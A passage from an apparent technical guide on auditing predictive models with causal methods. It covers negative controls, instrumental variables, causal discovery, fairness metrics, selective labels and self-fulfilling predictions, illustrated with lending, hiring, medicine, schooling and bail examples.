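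An auditor should ask what determined the feature's value and whether the lender recorded those factors. Small errors for job training do not show that errors will be small in lending. Chetty and colleagues say that using their approach in another field would require experiments there to measure the bias.

The same dataset can give good or bad causal estimates, depending on the analysis. In December 2022, Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random set of devices, while some other users had already chosen to switch it on. In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, Young and Dillon (2026) tried to reproduce the experiment's results from the second group. For a general measure of performance, all five methods agreed with the experiment within the margin of error. This took careful work, including dropping the 32% of cases with poor overlap. When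 they used badly tuned prediction models, the estimates were no better than a simple comparison of averages.

For the outcome the feature was designed to change, the same methods estimated a fall of 54%, when the true figure was 43%. The researchers suspect a missing confounder, but a standard sensitivity analysis would not have revealed the error. A hidden confounder would have to explain about 75% of the remaining variation in both feature use and outcome to reduce this inaccurate estimate to zero, compared with 1.31% for the accurate estimate. The inaccurate estimate looked more robust because the effect was so large that even a serious bias could not cancel it.

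Young and Dillon recommend also testing against values that matter for the decision, such as the cost of the treatment. Auditors often judge a hypothetical confounder by comparing it with the strongest one in the records, but *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) cautions that such comparisons cannot rule out confounding.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the true effect should be zero. An auditor can replace the outcome with one that the feature cannot affect, or replace the feature with one that cannot affect the outcome. If an association still appears, something other than causation is producing it.

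Lisa Jackson and colleagues (2006) applied this test to flu vaccines in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*. They followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over across eight years. In flu season, vaccinated people were 44% less likely to die than unvaccinated people. But before flu season, when there was almost no flu to prevent, they were 61% less likely to die. Healthier people had evidently been more likely to get vaccinated. Adjusting for recorded diagnoses made the apparent benefit even larger, so those records did not capture the difference in health. The comparison therefore greatly exaggerated the vaccine's benefit, though the vaccine may still have prevented some deaths.

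The lender could check whether night applicants missed more phone bills in the year before they applied. Applying at night cannot cause an earlier missed payment, so a difference would point to a confounder such as income. The auditor could use the hour at which customers created their online accounts, perhaps years earlier, as a substitute feature.

Negative controls could also have exposed the problem in the SHAP example. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, but customers with a greater need for the product report more bugs and renew more often. An analyst who knew that reporting bugs doesn't affect renewal could have taken the association between them as a warning that hidden differences in need might also bias the discount estimate.

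A negative control is informative only if it shares the suspected confounders. For example, if unstable income did not affect whether people paid their phone bills, finding no difference in missed bills would provide no evidence about whether income confounds the loan data. Sood (2025) concludes in *Causal Debiasing for Robust Machine Learning* that tests of this kind provide at most partial assurance.

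### Instrumental variables

When a confounder is missing from the records, an instrumental variable may still allow an estimate. An instrument shifts the feature, shares no causes with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the feature. Dillon and colleagues give the example of emails that encourage a random subset of customers to use a product feature. The lender might have records of an old campaign that emailed a random half of applicants, suggesting they apply by day. The estimated effect is the difference in default rates between the two halves, divided by the difference in their shares of night applications. If the email cut night applications from 40% to 30% and both halves defaulted at 11%, the estimate would be 0/0.10, or zero. Assuming the email pushed nobody towards applying at night, this estimate describes only the people whose application time it changed. An email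 that also mentioned repayment dates would be an invalid instrument because it could affect default directly. This method also requires a lot of data. If applying at night raised the default rate by 8.75 percentage points, this email would lower it by only 0.875 points, and detecting that would take about 19,000 applicants in each half.

### Inferring the diagram from the data

All of these methods need at least part of a diagram. Causal discovery algorithms try to infer it from the data. Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour's PC algorithm begins with a line between every pair of variables. It removes the line between two variables if they are independent, on their own or after adjusting for some of the others. It then looks for colliders, where it can identify which way the arrows point.

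In the earlier selection example, having a guarantor and having a clean repayment record both affected approval. They were independent among all applicants but associated among approved ones. The algorithm would draw guarantor → approval ← clean record, because no other arrangement of the two lines fits those facts.

The hour of application is harder. The hour and default are independent within each income group, so the algorithm removes the line between them. Three diagrams remain:

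- hour ← income → default
- hour → income → default
- hour ← income ← default

All three causal structures imply the same independence, so more data cannot distinguish them. Default happens after the application, which rules out the third. In the first, applying at night has no effect on default, but in the second it makes income unstable, which raises the default rate by 8.75 points. The auditor rejects the second because applying at night does not plausibly destabilise anyone's income, and this knowledge comes from outside the data. Data from several settings, however, can sometimes narrow the choice, as in invariant causal prediction.

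The algorithm also assumes there are no hidden confounders and that no two effects cancel out exactly. A related algorithm, FCI, allows for hidden confounders but leaves more arrows undecided. Errors in the independence tests can spread, because wrongly removing one line affects the directions of others.

Results on real data are mixed. Sachs and colleagues (2005) recovered most of the known links among 11 proteins in human immune cells, but they had data from experiments that stimulated or blocked individual proteins. *CausalBench* (Chevalley and colleagues, 2022) tested algorithms on much larger gene experiments. Many scaled poorly to the number of genes, and methods that used the experimental interventions generally did no better than those that did not.

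With only two variables, independence tests can't show which causes the other, so some methods use the shape of the relation instead. Mooij and colleagues (2016) tried such methods on 100 real pairs of variables whose causal direction was known, such as altitude and temperature. One of the best methods was right about 63% of the time, give or take 10 points, compared with 50% for guessing.

An algorithm can do well on simulated data by exploiting a pattern that the simulation itself creates. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that variables in common simulations tend to vary more the further they are down the causal chain. A crude method that sorted variables by their variance matched several leading algorithms, and those algorithms did much worse once the researchers put all the variables on the same scale.

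Auditors can more safely use independence tests to challenge a diagram that people have drawn. If the diagram shows income as the only link between the hour of application and default, night and day applicants with the same income should default equally often. If 8% of night applicants and 5% of day applicants with stable income defaulted, and the sample was large enough to rule out chance, then either the diagram is wrong or the income records are inaccurate.

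## Checking outcomes across groups and tracing where a gap comes from

Even if applying at night does not cause default, a lender that refuses night applicants may turn away far more people from one ethnic group than from another. Many audits of hiring and lending models therefore compare results between groups defined by race, sex or age. The simplest comparisons need only the model's decisions and each person's group. They can show a gap, but tracing its source requires causal assumptions.

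### What audits compare

The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable decision, such as a job interview. Auditors usually divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If a hiring tool selects 40% of group A and 30% of group B, the ratio is 0.75. Under the US four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact and can prompt an investigation.

The rule comes from 1978 US agency guidelines that may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that they were unlawful, and OPM, the federal personnel office, has since removed them from its hiring regulations. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, plans to rescind them too. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that this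 proposal has gone to the White House for review. Rescinding the guidelines would not change the underlying statute. If a plaintiff shows that a selection procedure causes a disparate impact, the employer must still prove that the procedure is job-related and necessary for the business.

Audits also compare error rates, such as the share of creditworthy people in each group that a lender refuses. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports an error-rate gap alongside the selection-rate ratio. To calculate such gaps, an auditor needs the true outcomes of people the model would refuse, which a lender knows only if it approved them anyway.

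To check calibration by group, the auditor takes people with similar scores and compares predicted with actual outcomes in each group. If the model gives people a 20% risk of default, about 20% of those people should default in each group. A score can pass this check and still be unfair if its label is a poor proxy for the outcome that matters, as happened with the health-cost algorithm.

### Why error rates and calibration conflict

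Suppose the lender now bases its decisions on income. It predicts a 20% risk for people with unstable income, whom it refuses, and 5% for everyone else. The auditor tests this rule on 2,000 past applicants, all of whom received loans.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable income | 200 people, 40 defaults | 600 people, 120 defaults |
| Stable income | 800 people, 40 defaults | 400 people, 20 defaults |
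| Overall default rate | 8% | 14% |
| Good borrowers the rule would refuse | 160 of 920 (17.4%) | 480 of 860 (55.8%) |
| Defaulters the rule would approve | 40 of 80 (50%) | 20 of 140 (14.3%) |

The predictions are perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet a good borrower in group B is more than three times as likely to be refused as one in the other group. This happens because more people in group B have unstable income, and most people with unstable income repay.

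Chouldechova showed in 2017 that these quantities are tied together. If p is a group's default rate, then

Share of good borrowers refused = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × t

where v is the share of refused people who would default and t is the share of defaulters the rule refuses. For group A this gives 0.08/0.92 × 0.8/0.2 × 0.5, or 17.4%. If v and t are the same in both groups but p differs, the share of good borrowers refused must differ too. The exceptions are trivial, such as a rule that refuses only people who would default.

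The lender could equalise one error rate by treating the groups differently. If it refused only 31% of group B's applicants with unstable income, chosen at random, it would refuse 17.4% of good borrowers in both groups. But it would then approve 73% of group B's defaulters, compared with 50% of group A's.

This conflict led to a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true, so the written test plan should specify which gap matters for the decision and why.

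### When a gap is only noise

A ratio of 0.75 can easily arise by chance in a small sample. Suppose the hiring tool selected 16 of 40 people in group A and 12 of 40 in group B. The usual test divides the gap in selection rates by its standard error:

z = (s_A − s_B) / √[p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

Here s is a group's selection rate, n is its size, and p̂ is the selection rate for both groups together (35%). This gives z = 0.10/0.107, or about 0.94. If the true rates were equal, z would fall beyond 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time, so 0.94 is no evidence of a difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.41 to 1.38. With 4,000 people per group and the same rates, z is about 9.4 and the interval runs from 0.71 to 0.80.

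An auditor who looked only at the ratio would raise many false alarms. If the tool's true selection rate were 35% for both groups, samples of 40 people from each would produce a ratio below 0.8, with either group lower, about 45% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between true selection rates of 30% and 40%, the auditor would need about 360 people in each group.

In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) propose replacing fixed thresholds with significance tests that adapt to group size. When fewer than 30 people in either group were selected or refused, they use a Bayesian method. It simulates thousands of pairs of selection rates that are plausible given the data, and reports a gap only if the middle 95% of the simulated differences excludes zero. If 12 of 40 people are selected in one group and 16 of 40 in the other, that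 range is about −11 to +30 percentage points, so the method reports no gap.

Some groups are too small to test. If a tool refuses 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before Ferrara and colleagues can conclude that it is at a disadvantage. The chance of 35 refusals in a row at that rate is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%. This minimum size often prevents auditors from checking groups that combine several traits, such as older Black women.

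Dropping the threshold would cause a different problem because, as with the matched-pair test, even a trivial gap is statistically significant in a large enough sample. It is better to report the ratio with its confidence interval, which shows both the size of the gap and how certain it is. Ferrara and colleagues also treat the four-fifths rule as a limit of 0.2 on the difference between selection rates. Rates of 30% and 40% would pass that limit but fail the actual rule, because their ratio is 0.75.

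### Hiring tools that looked fair in the aggregate

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of deployed hiring algorithms, found gaps that earlier checks had missed. It analysed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. A single vendor, pymetrics, had screened all the applications. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

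These tools had done well in earlier audits. When researchers from pymetrics pooled all the applications, they found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US rules. In a study funded by the company, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the training process constrained the models to avoid adverse impact.

Bommasani and colleagues got the same result as the company when they pooled the data. The tools recommended 58.3% of White applicants, and the other groups' rates were all at least 90% of that. They then tested each position separately and counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

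| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Pooled ratio to White applicants | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations at the most-selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

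The correction keeps the expected share of false discoveries at 5%, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the 82 positions. But the researchers compared each group with whichever group did best at that position, and picking the highest of several noisy rates exaggerates the gaps somewhat. About 60% of applicants had not reported their race, and many positions had too little data to test, so the study may also have missed some gaps.

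Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, claims more than the paper does. It states that the tools "increase racial bias", but the study did not measure how the same employers would have screened applicants without them. It also reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions with adverse impact, but that figure is the share of applications. The share of applicants is 30.7%.

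The study covers one vendor, whose games may work differently from tools that read résumés. The study had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job, and no record of whom employers hired. Even without that information, adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law.

The study also found that 10% of the people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies, rejections were consistent with independent decisions. Group comparisons would have missed the study's finding, because people in any group can be rejected everywhere even when selection rates are equal.

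### How pooling can hide or create a gap

Stanford HAI illustrates how pooled rates can hide gaps between groups with an imaginary tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs but not for finance jobs. For example, suppose 500 Black and 500 White people apply for each kind of job. The tool recommends 400 of the Black applicants for warehouse work and 200 for finance, and 300 of the White applicants for each. The pooled rate is 60% for both groups, a ratio of 1. In finance, however, the tool recommends Black applicants at 0.67 times the rate of White applicants, and in warehouse work it recommends White applicants at 0.75 times the rate of Black applicants.

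Pooling can also create a gap that no employer is responsible for. Suppose one employer selects 60% of applicants from every group and another selects 20%. If three quarters of group A but only one quarter of group B apply to the first employer, and the rest apply to the second, the pooled rates are 50% and 30%. The ratio is 0.6, although each employer selects both groups at the same rate. Similarly, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of male and 35% of female applicants to graduate school in 1973, largely because women were more likely to apply to departments that rejected most applicants.

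Grouping similar jobs does not solve the problem. When Bommasani and colleagues averaged the ratios within each broad occupation, only architecture and engineering fell below 0.8 for Black or Asian applicants. They recommend that auditors test each position separately and note that official guidance for New York City's audit law appears to combine data from several employers. Testing by position leaves fewer people in each test, so a position with 40 applicants per group may pass only because the data are too sparse to reveal a gap. An auditor can combine positions that use the same model at the same employer, provided the report also shows the separate results.

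### Why a ratio cannot identify the mechanism

Even a precise ratio for each job does not explain how a gap arose, and different causes call for different remedies. Stanford University (2026) reports that the researchers do not yet know why the hiring tools are biased. A tool could select 40% of group A and 30% of group B because it penalises people for being in group B, because it rewards an internship that fewer people in group B have done, or because the groups grew up in different places.

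Equal rates don't reveal the mechanism either. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a model might favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two biases cancel out.

Ferrara proposes to detect this by training a second model to guess people's group from the Shapley values behind their scores. If the second model does better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the original model treats the groups differently. That conclusion is too strong, because the second model can also beat chance when the groups differ only in their inputs. Suppose a tool gives everyone the same credit for an internship, which half of group A and a quarter of group B have done. The second model could guess the group with an AUC of 0.625 from the internship's Shapley values alone.

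### Dividing a gap into direct, indirect and confounded parts

With a causal diagram, an auditor can estimate how much each route contributes to the gap. Suppose group A grew up speaking a country's majority language and group B grew up speaking its minority language. Speaking the majority language helps people get internships. People raised in cities are more likely to speak it, and the hiring tool also favours city schools. Half of group A and a quarter of group B have done an internship. 60% of group A and 30% of group B grew up in a city.

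Every applicant starts with a 22% chance of selection. An internship adds 20 percentage points, a city upbringing adds 10, and speaking the majority language adds 2. Group A's selection rate is 22 + 2 + 10 + 6 = 40%, and group B's is 22 + 5 + 3 = 30%.

| Part of the gap | Route | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | language → selection | 2 points |
| Indirect effect | language → internship → selection | 20 × (0.50 − 0.25) = 5 points |
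| Confounding | language ← upbringing → selection | 10 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 3 points |

Zhang and Bareinboim gave a general formula for this division in 2018. Let M stand for the mediators (here, internships), Z for the confounders (upbringing) and Y for selection. Each sum runs over all values of m and z:

Direct = Σ [P(Y | A, m, z) − P(Y | B, m, z)] × P(m | B, z) × P(z | B)

Indirect = Σ P(Y | A, m, z) × [P(m | A, z) − P(m | B, z)] × P(z | B)

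Confounded = Σ P(Y | A, m, z) × P(m | A, z) × [P(z | A) − P(z | B)]

The three sums always add up to the observed gap, even if the diagram is wrong, so the fact that they add up is no evidence that the diagram is right. Each part needs its own assumptions before an auditor can interpret it causally:

- **Direct effect:** the auditor has recorded every mediator and every confounder. An unrecorded route, such as an accent in a video interview, would count as part of the direct effect.
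- **Indirect effect:** no hidden factor affects both language and internships, or both internships and selection. There must also be no third variable, such as schooling, that language affects and that in turn affects both internships and selection.
- **Confounding:** upbringing affects language and not the reverse. If landlords in the cities had turned away families who spoke the minority language, upbringing would be a mediator, and its 3 points would belong to the indirect effect.

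The two groups must also overlap on internships and upbringing. An auditor who can run the tool can use a matched-pair test to avoid most of these assumptions for the direct effect.

A gap can sometimes be divided among its sources in more than one way. If an internship added 20 points for group A but only 10 for group B, the difference in internships would account for 5 points of the gap under group A's rule and 2.5 under group B's. The auditor should report both figures.

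Dividing a gap into direct and indirect effects does not determine whether it is fair. An indirect effect through internships may be justified if internships prepare people for the job, but not if they only reflect whose parents knew an employer.

### Whether race or sex can be a cause

Some statisticians deny that race or sex has a causal effect. Paul Holland argued in 1986 that there is "no causation without manipulation". A causal effect is the difference between what would happen to the same person under two conditions, but nobody can assign a person a different race. Someone of another race would probably also have had different ancestors, neighbours and schooling, so it is unclear what the comparison should hold fixed.

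One reply is to ask, as Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011, what would happen if a decision-maker perceived an applicant's race differently. Experimenters can change that perception, as they do in paired-résumé tests. This approach gives the direct effect a clear meaning but leaves out any disadvantage that occurred before the application.

VanderWeele and Robinson suggested in 2014 that researchers ask how much of a gap would remain if the groups had the same distribution of some feature that people can change. In the language example, raising group B's internship rate to 50% would close 5 of the 10 points, whether or not language counts as a cause. Pearl rejects Holland's premise that a cause must be something people can manipulate; the moon, for example, causes tides although nobody can move it.

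The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann raised a deeper objection in 2019, arguing that race is not a separate trait that can be switched while the rest of a person's life stays the same. On this view, unequal schooling and housing are part of what race is in a society, so adjusting for them removes some of what the auditor set out to measure. More data cannot resolve this disagreement, but an auditor can largely avoid it by describing a specific change, such as a different name on the application or equal access to internships, and reporting how much of the gap that change would close.

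## Testing whether using the model improves outcomes

An auditor who knows which inputs a model uses and where a gap between groups comes from may still not know whether the model makes anyone better off. Finding out requires comparing outcomes with and without the model. Often the auditor must first deal with outcomes that are missing because an earlier decision prevented them.

### Outcomes that nobody recorded

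A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which records contain outcomes only for cases that an earlier decision let through. Suppose a lender received 1,000 applications and approved 600, and 60 of the approved borrowers defaulted, a rate of 10%. If the lender had approved everyone, the default rate could have been as low as 6% (if none of the 400 refused applicants had defaulted) or as high as 46% (if all of them had).

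Those limits require no assumptions, but they are too wide to be much use. To narrow them, the auditor has to assume a range for the refused applicants' default rate. If that rate is between one and three times the approved applicants' rate, there would be between 40 and 120 more defaults, and the overall default rate would be between 10% and 18%.

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, turn this reasoning into a general method. They compare refused and approved applicants who have the same recorded features x:

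P(default | x) = P(default | approved, x) + P(refused | x) × d(x)

Here d(x) is the refused applicants' default rate minus the approved applicants' rate. The auditor chooses lower and upper limits for d(x), and the formula converts them into limits for the default rate. With no features, limits of 0 and 20 percentage points give 10% + 0.4 × 0 = 10% and 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 18%, as before.

The method also gives upper and lower limits for a model's error rates. Suppose the auditor uses the same 1,000 applications to test a new score that flags people as high-risk, and assumes that refused applicants default at one to two times the rate of approved applicants with the same flag.

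| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 100 people, 20 defaults (20%) | 500 people, 40 defaults (8%) |
| Refused | 300 people | 100 people |
| Possible defaults among the refused | 60 to 120 | 8 to 16 |

Among approved borrowers, the score flagged 20 of the 60 defaulters, or 33%. Among all applicants, it would flag at least 80 of 136 (59%) and at most 140 of 188 (74%). Under this assumption, the figure for approved borrowers is much too low because the lender had already refused most of the people the score flags.

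The limits need some justification, which can come from a proxy outcome that exists for everyone, such as whether applicants, including those refused, defaulted on credit from other companies. Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank, where outcomes were also missing for people who turned down the bank's terms. If hidden differences were ignored, a benchmark credit score would appear more accurate for people with higher incomes. They calculated how large the hidden differences would have to be for this gap to disappear, much as an E-value does for a confounder. The auditor then has to judge whether differences of that size are plausible.

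### Lenient and strict decision-makers

Differences between decision-makers can narrow the limits further. Suppose the lender assigns applications to loan officers at random, and the figures above come from a strict officer, who approved 600 of 1,000 applicants and saw 60 default. A lenient officer approved 900 of another 1,000, and 126 defaulted. Random assignment gave both officers the same mix of applicants, apart from chance differences. From the lenient officer's records, the overall default rate is between 12.6% and 22.6%, a far narrower range than the strict officer's 6% to 46%.

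If the lenient officer would also approve everyone the strict one approves, the applicants whom only the lenient officer would approve have a default rate of 22%, because the 300 extra approvals came with 66 extra defaults. But officers often disagree about who is risky as well as about how much risk to accept, and then the 22% is not the default rate of any particular group. The limits of 12.6% and 22.6% hold even when officers disagree in this way, but they require that an officer affects default only by approving or refusing the loan. They would not hold if lenient officers also set smaller instalments.

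Missing outcomes also make it harder to tell whether a fairer model exists, which can matter in US discrimination law. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies the fairness–accuracy frontier. A model is on this frontier if any alternative that improved its fairness, or its accuracy for either of two groups, would make another of these three measures worse. With selective labels, the auditor doesn't know the errors of the current model or the alternatives.

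Sometimes an alternative is better whatever the missing outcomes are. Suppose a model refuses 200 applicants of a certain type in each of two equally large groups. In each group, the lender had approved 180 of the 200, and only 10 of those defaulted. Refusing all 200 is a mistake for at least 170 of them, while approving them all is a mistake for at most 30, even if the 20 with unknown outcomes would all have defaulted. Switching to approval would therefore make the model more accurate for both groups without changing the gap between their approval rates.

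Liu, Molinari and Velez give a test for whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put a yes-or-no model on the frontier. If none would, they show how to construct a single better alternative. This result applies when accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means equal decision rates. For other measures, they must assume that approved and refused people with the same recorded features have the same risk, which is the assumption Rambachan and colleagues aim to relax. The work is still theoretical, and real applications are in progress.

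The problem is harder in medicine, where some decisions make it impossible ever to observe the outcome. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients who had survived a cardiac arrest long enough to reach hospital. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, usually because doctors had withdrawn life support or because another condition, such as organ failure, had intervened. A model trained with all these deaths labelled as failures to recover may mainly learn to predict when doctors withdraw life support.

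Between three and five experts estimated each of these patients' chances of recovery under continued treatment. Models with similar AUCs on patients with known outcomes gave quite different estimates for the others, a difference that a test on known outcomes alone would miss. Training a model to match the experts more closely generally made it less accurate for patients with known outcomes. The experts' estimates are only opinions, so the study cannot determine which model is right.

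### Predictions that make themselves come true

If doctors stop treating patients because a model predicts they will die, those patients are more likely to die, and the model will look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) works out when this happens. In its hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and then treats only patients predicted to do well. But fast-growing tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

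Some invented numbers show what happens to the AUC. Suppose there are 100 patients of each type.

| | Survive six months when all get radiotherapy | Survive six months when the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 (still treated) |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 (no longer treated) |
| Model's AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Using the model causes 20 more deaths, but its AUC rises because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. A team monitoring only the AUC would conclude that the launch went well.

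A useful model can show the opposite pattern, with outcomes improving while its AUC falls. In the earlier lending example, 20% of the 400 applicants with unstable income defaulted, as did 5% of the 600 with stable income. A model that predicts those rates has an AUC of 0.68. If the lender used the predictions to offer flexible repayments to everyone with unstable income, and this cut their default rate to 8%, there would be 48 fewer defaults and the AUC would fall to 0.56. Withdrawing the model because its AUC fell would bring those defaults back.

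van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results under these conditions:

- The treatment, the outcome and the feature each have only two possible values.
- Before the model, either everyone got the treatment or no one did.
- With the model, people whose predicted probability is above a cut-off get the treatment, so one group is treated and the other is not.
- The share of patients in each group is the same before and after.

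The AUC then cannot fall if the treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely in either group and both groups contain a mix of outcomes. In the radiotherapy example, the predicted outcome is survival, and radiotherapy doesn't reduce anyone's chance of surviving.

Only one group's treatment changes under these conditions, so the direction of the change in AUC reveals whether that group gained or lost:

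| Treated before | Treated with the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | People with a good predicted outcome | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | People with a good predicted outcome | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | People at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | People at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

van Amsterdam and colleagues offer this table for checking models that hospitals have already launched without a proper test. They do not recommend it as a way of evaluating new ones.

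Using a model can make it miscalibrated by changing outcomes. In the radiotherapy example, the model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that was calibrated on the old data, and that treats some groups differently from others, stays calibrated after launch only if, for every group, either the treatment did not change or it has no effect on the outcome. Under their conditions, a model that is calibrated both before and after launch has changed no group's outcomes.

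An auditor should be careful about applying this result to a real model with many features. Suppose that the model predicts 40% survival for two types of patient, and that withdrawing treatment in response lowers survival by five points for one type and raises it by five points for the other. If the types are equally common, the model remains perfectly calibrated even though its use has changed both groups' outcomes. A loss of calibration is also ambiguous, since a new drug or a different mix of patients could cause it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend measuring patients' outcomes directly, ideally in a trial that randomly assigns which caregivers can use the model.

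### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

When an organisation already uses a model for everyone, a cut-off in the score can sometimes substitute for a trial. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) uses one to study the state's dropout early-warning system, which labels pupils as low, moderate or high risk before they start high school. The labels sort pupils well. Across about 215,000 pupils, nearly 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and just under 70% of high-risk pupils, and the AUC was 0.80.

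These figures cannot show whether the warnings helped. Pupils labelled high-risk graduated at a rate 13 points lower than those labelled moderate-risk, but they were at greater risk to begin with. Perdomo and colleagues therefore used a regression discontinuity, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. The system adds a margin of error, usually about 0.03, to each pupil's predicted chance of graduating, and assigns the high-risk label if the result is below 0.785. A pupil with a prediction of 0.754 therefore gets the high-risk label, while one with 0.756 gets the moderate label, although the two are otherwise almost identical.

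The researchers fitted a separate straight line on each side of the cut-off and measured the jump between them:

Graduated = a + τ × labelled + b × distance + c × distance × labelled

*Distance* is how far the adjusted score is from 0.785, *labelled* is 1 for pupils below the cut-off and 0 for the rest, and τ is the effect of the high-risk label. The method assumes that nothing else relevant to graduation changes abruptly at 0.785. This is plausible because a computer calculates the scores, and neither pupils nor teachers can move a pupil across the cut-off.

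Perdomo and colleagues estimated from 1,888 pupils within 0.01 of the cut-off that the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). They estimated that a moderate-risk label, rather than a low-risk one, raised it by 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). The labels may have helped considerably or not at all. Based on the width of the first interval, a study of this size would detect a true effect of 5 points only about 30% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 7,100 pupils near the cut-off.

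The estimate also does not measure the effect of having a warning system, because it compares one label with another in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. It applies only to pupils near the cut-off, and a pupil with a predicted 30% chance of graduating may respond quite differently to extra help.

Perdomo and colleagues also question whether the state needs individual predictions. They trained one model on all the available features and another on only school and district features, then looked at the 11% of pupils each model ranked as most at risk. On-time graduation rates in those groups were 61% and 68% respectively. If extra help raises anyone's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, giving it to either group would produce about 360 more graduates in a year group of 65,000, so the better predictions would make no difference to the result. This argument assumes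 that the help works equally well for both groups, and the financial-aid reminders in New York show that such an assumption can be badly wrong. An auditor can still usefully ask a developer what the more accurate model achieves that a cruder one would not.

### Bail decisions in Dane County

A randomised trial can test whether using a model improves outcomes without relying on a cut-off. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court officials called commissioners hold a hearing soon after an arrest to decide whether to release someone on a signature alone or require cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers gave the commissioner and the lawyers the Public Safety Assessment in a randomly chosen half of these hearings. This tool uses age, the current charge and criminal history to score the risk of a new offence and of failing to appear in court. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation,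 which the commissioner may ignore.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results after a two-year follow-up. The tool changed decisions modestly. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new offences, commissioners released 45% on a signature when they saw the tool and 58% when they did not. But 28% of the group with the tool were accused of a new offence before their case ended, compared with 27% of the other group. There were no significant differences in violent offences, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities either.

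Griffin and colleagues conclude that the tool "simply had no effect" on these outcomes, which is a little too strong, because the trial rules out a large improvement but not a small one. An interim analysis of 1,891 cases covered about 40% of the trial, so the whole trial had roughly 4,700 cases. With that many, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in new offences would run from about −1.6 to +3.6 percentage points.

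They suggest two reasons for the result, and regard neither as certain. First, the share of people who missed a court date rose only modestly from the lowest scores to the highest, so the scores did not separate risky people from others very well. Second, bail itself may have little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave if released on a signature but not if given low cash bail. If that is right, even perfect predictions could have changed outcomes only slightly.

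The number of offences alone can't show whether the tool led to better decisions, because a judge could prevent offences by demanding bail from everyone. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) count two kinds of mistake in the interim data: releasing on a signature someone who then reoffends, and demanding bail from someone who would not have reoffended without it. The second kind is normally impossible to count, because nobody sees what people required to pay bail would have done if released on a signature.

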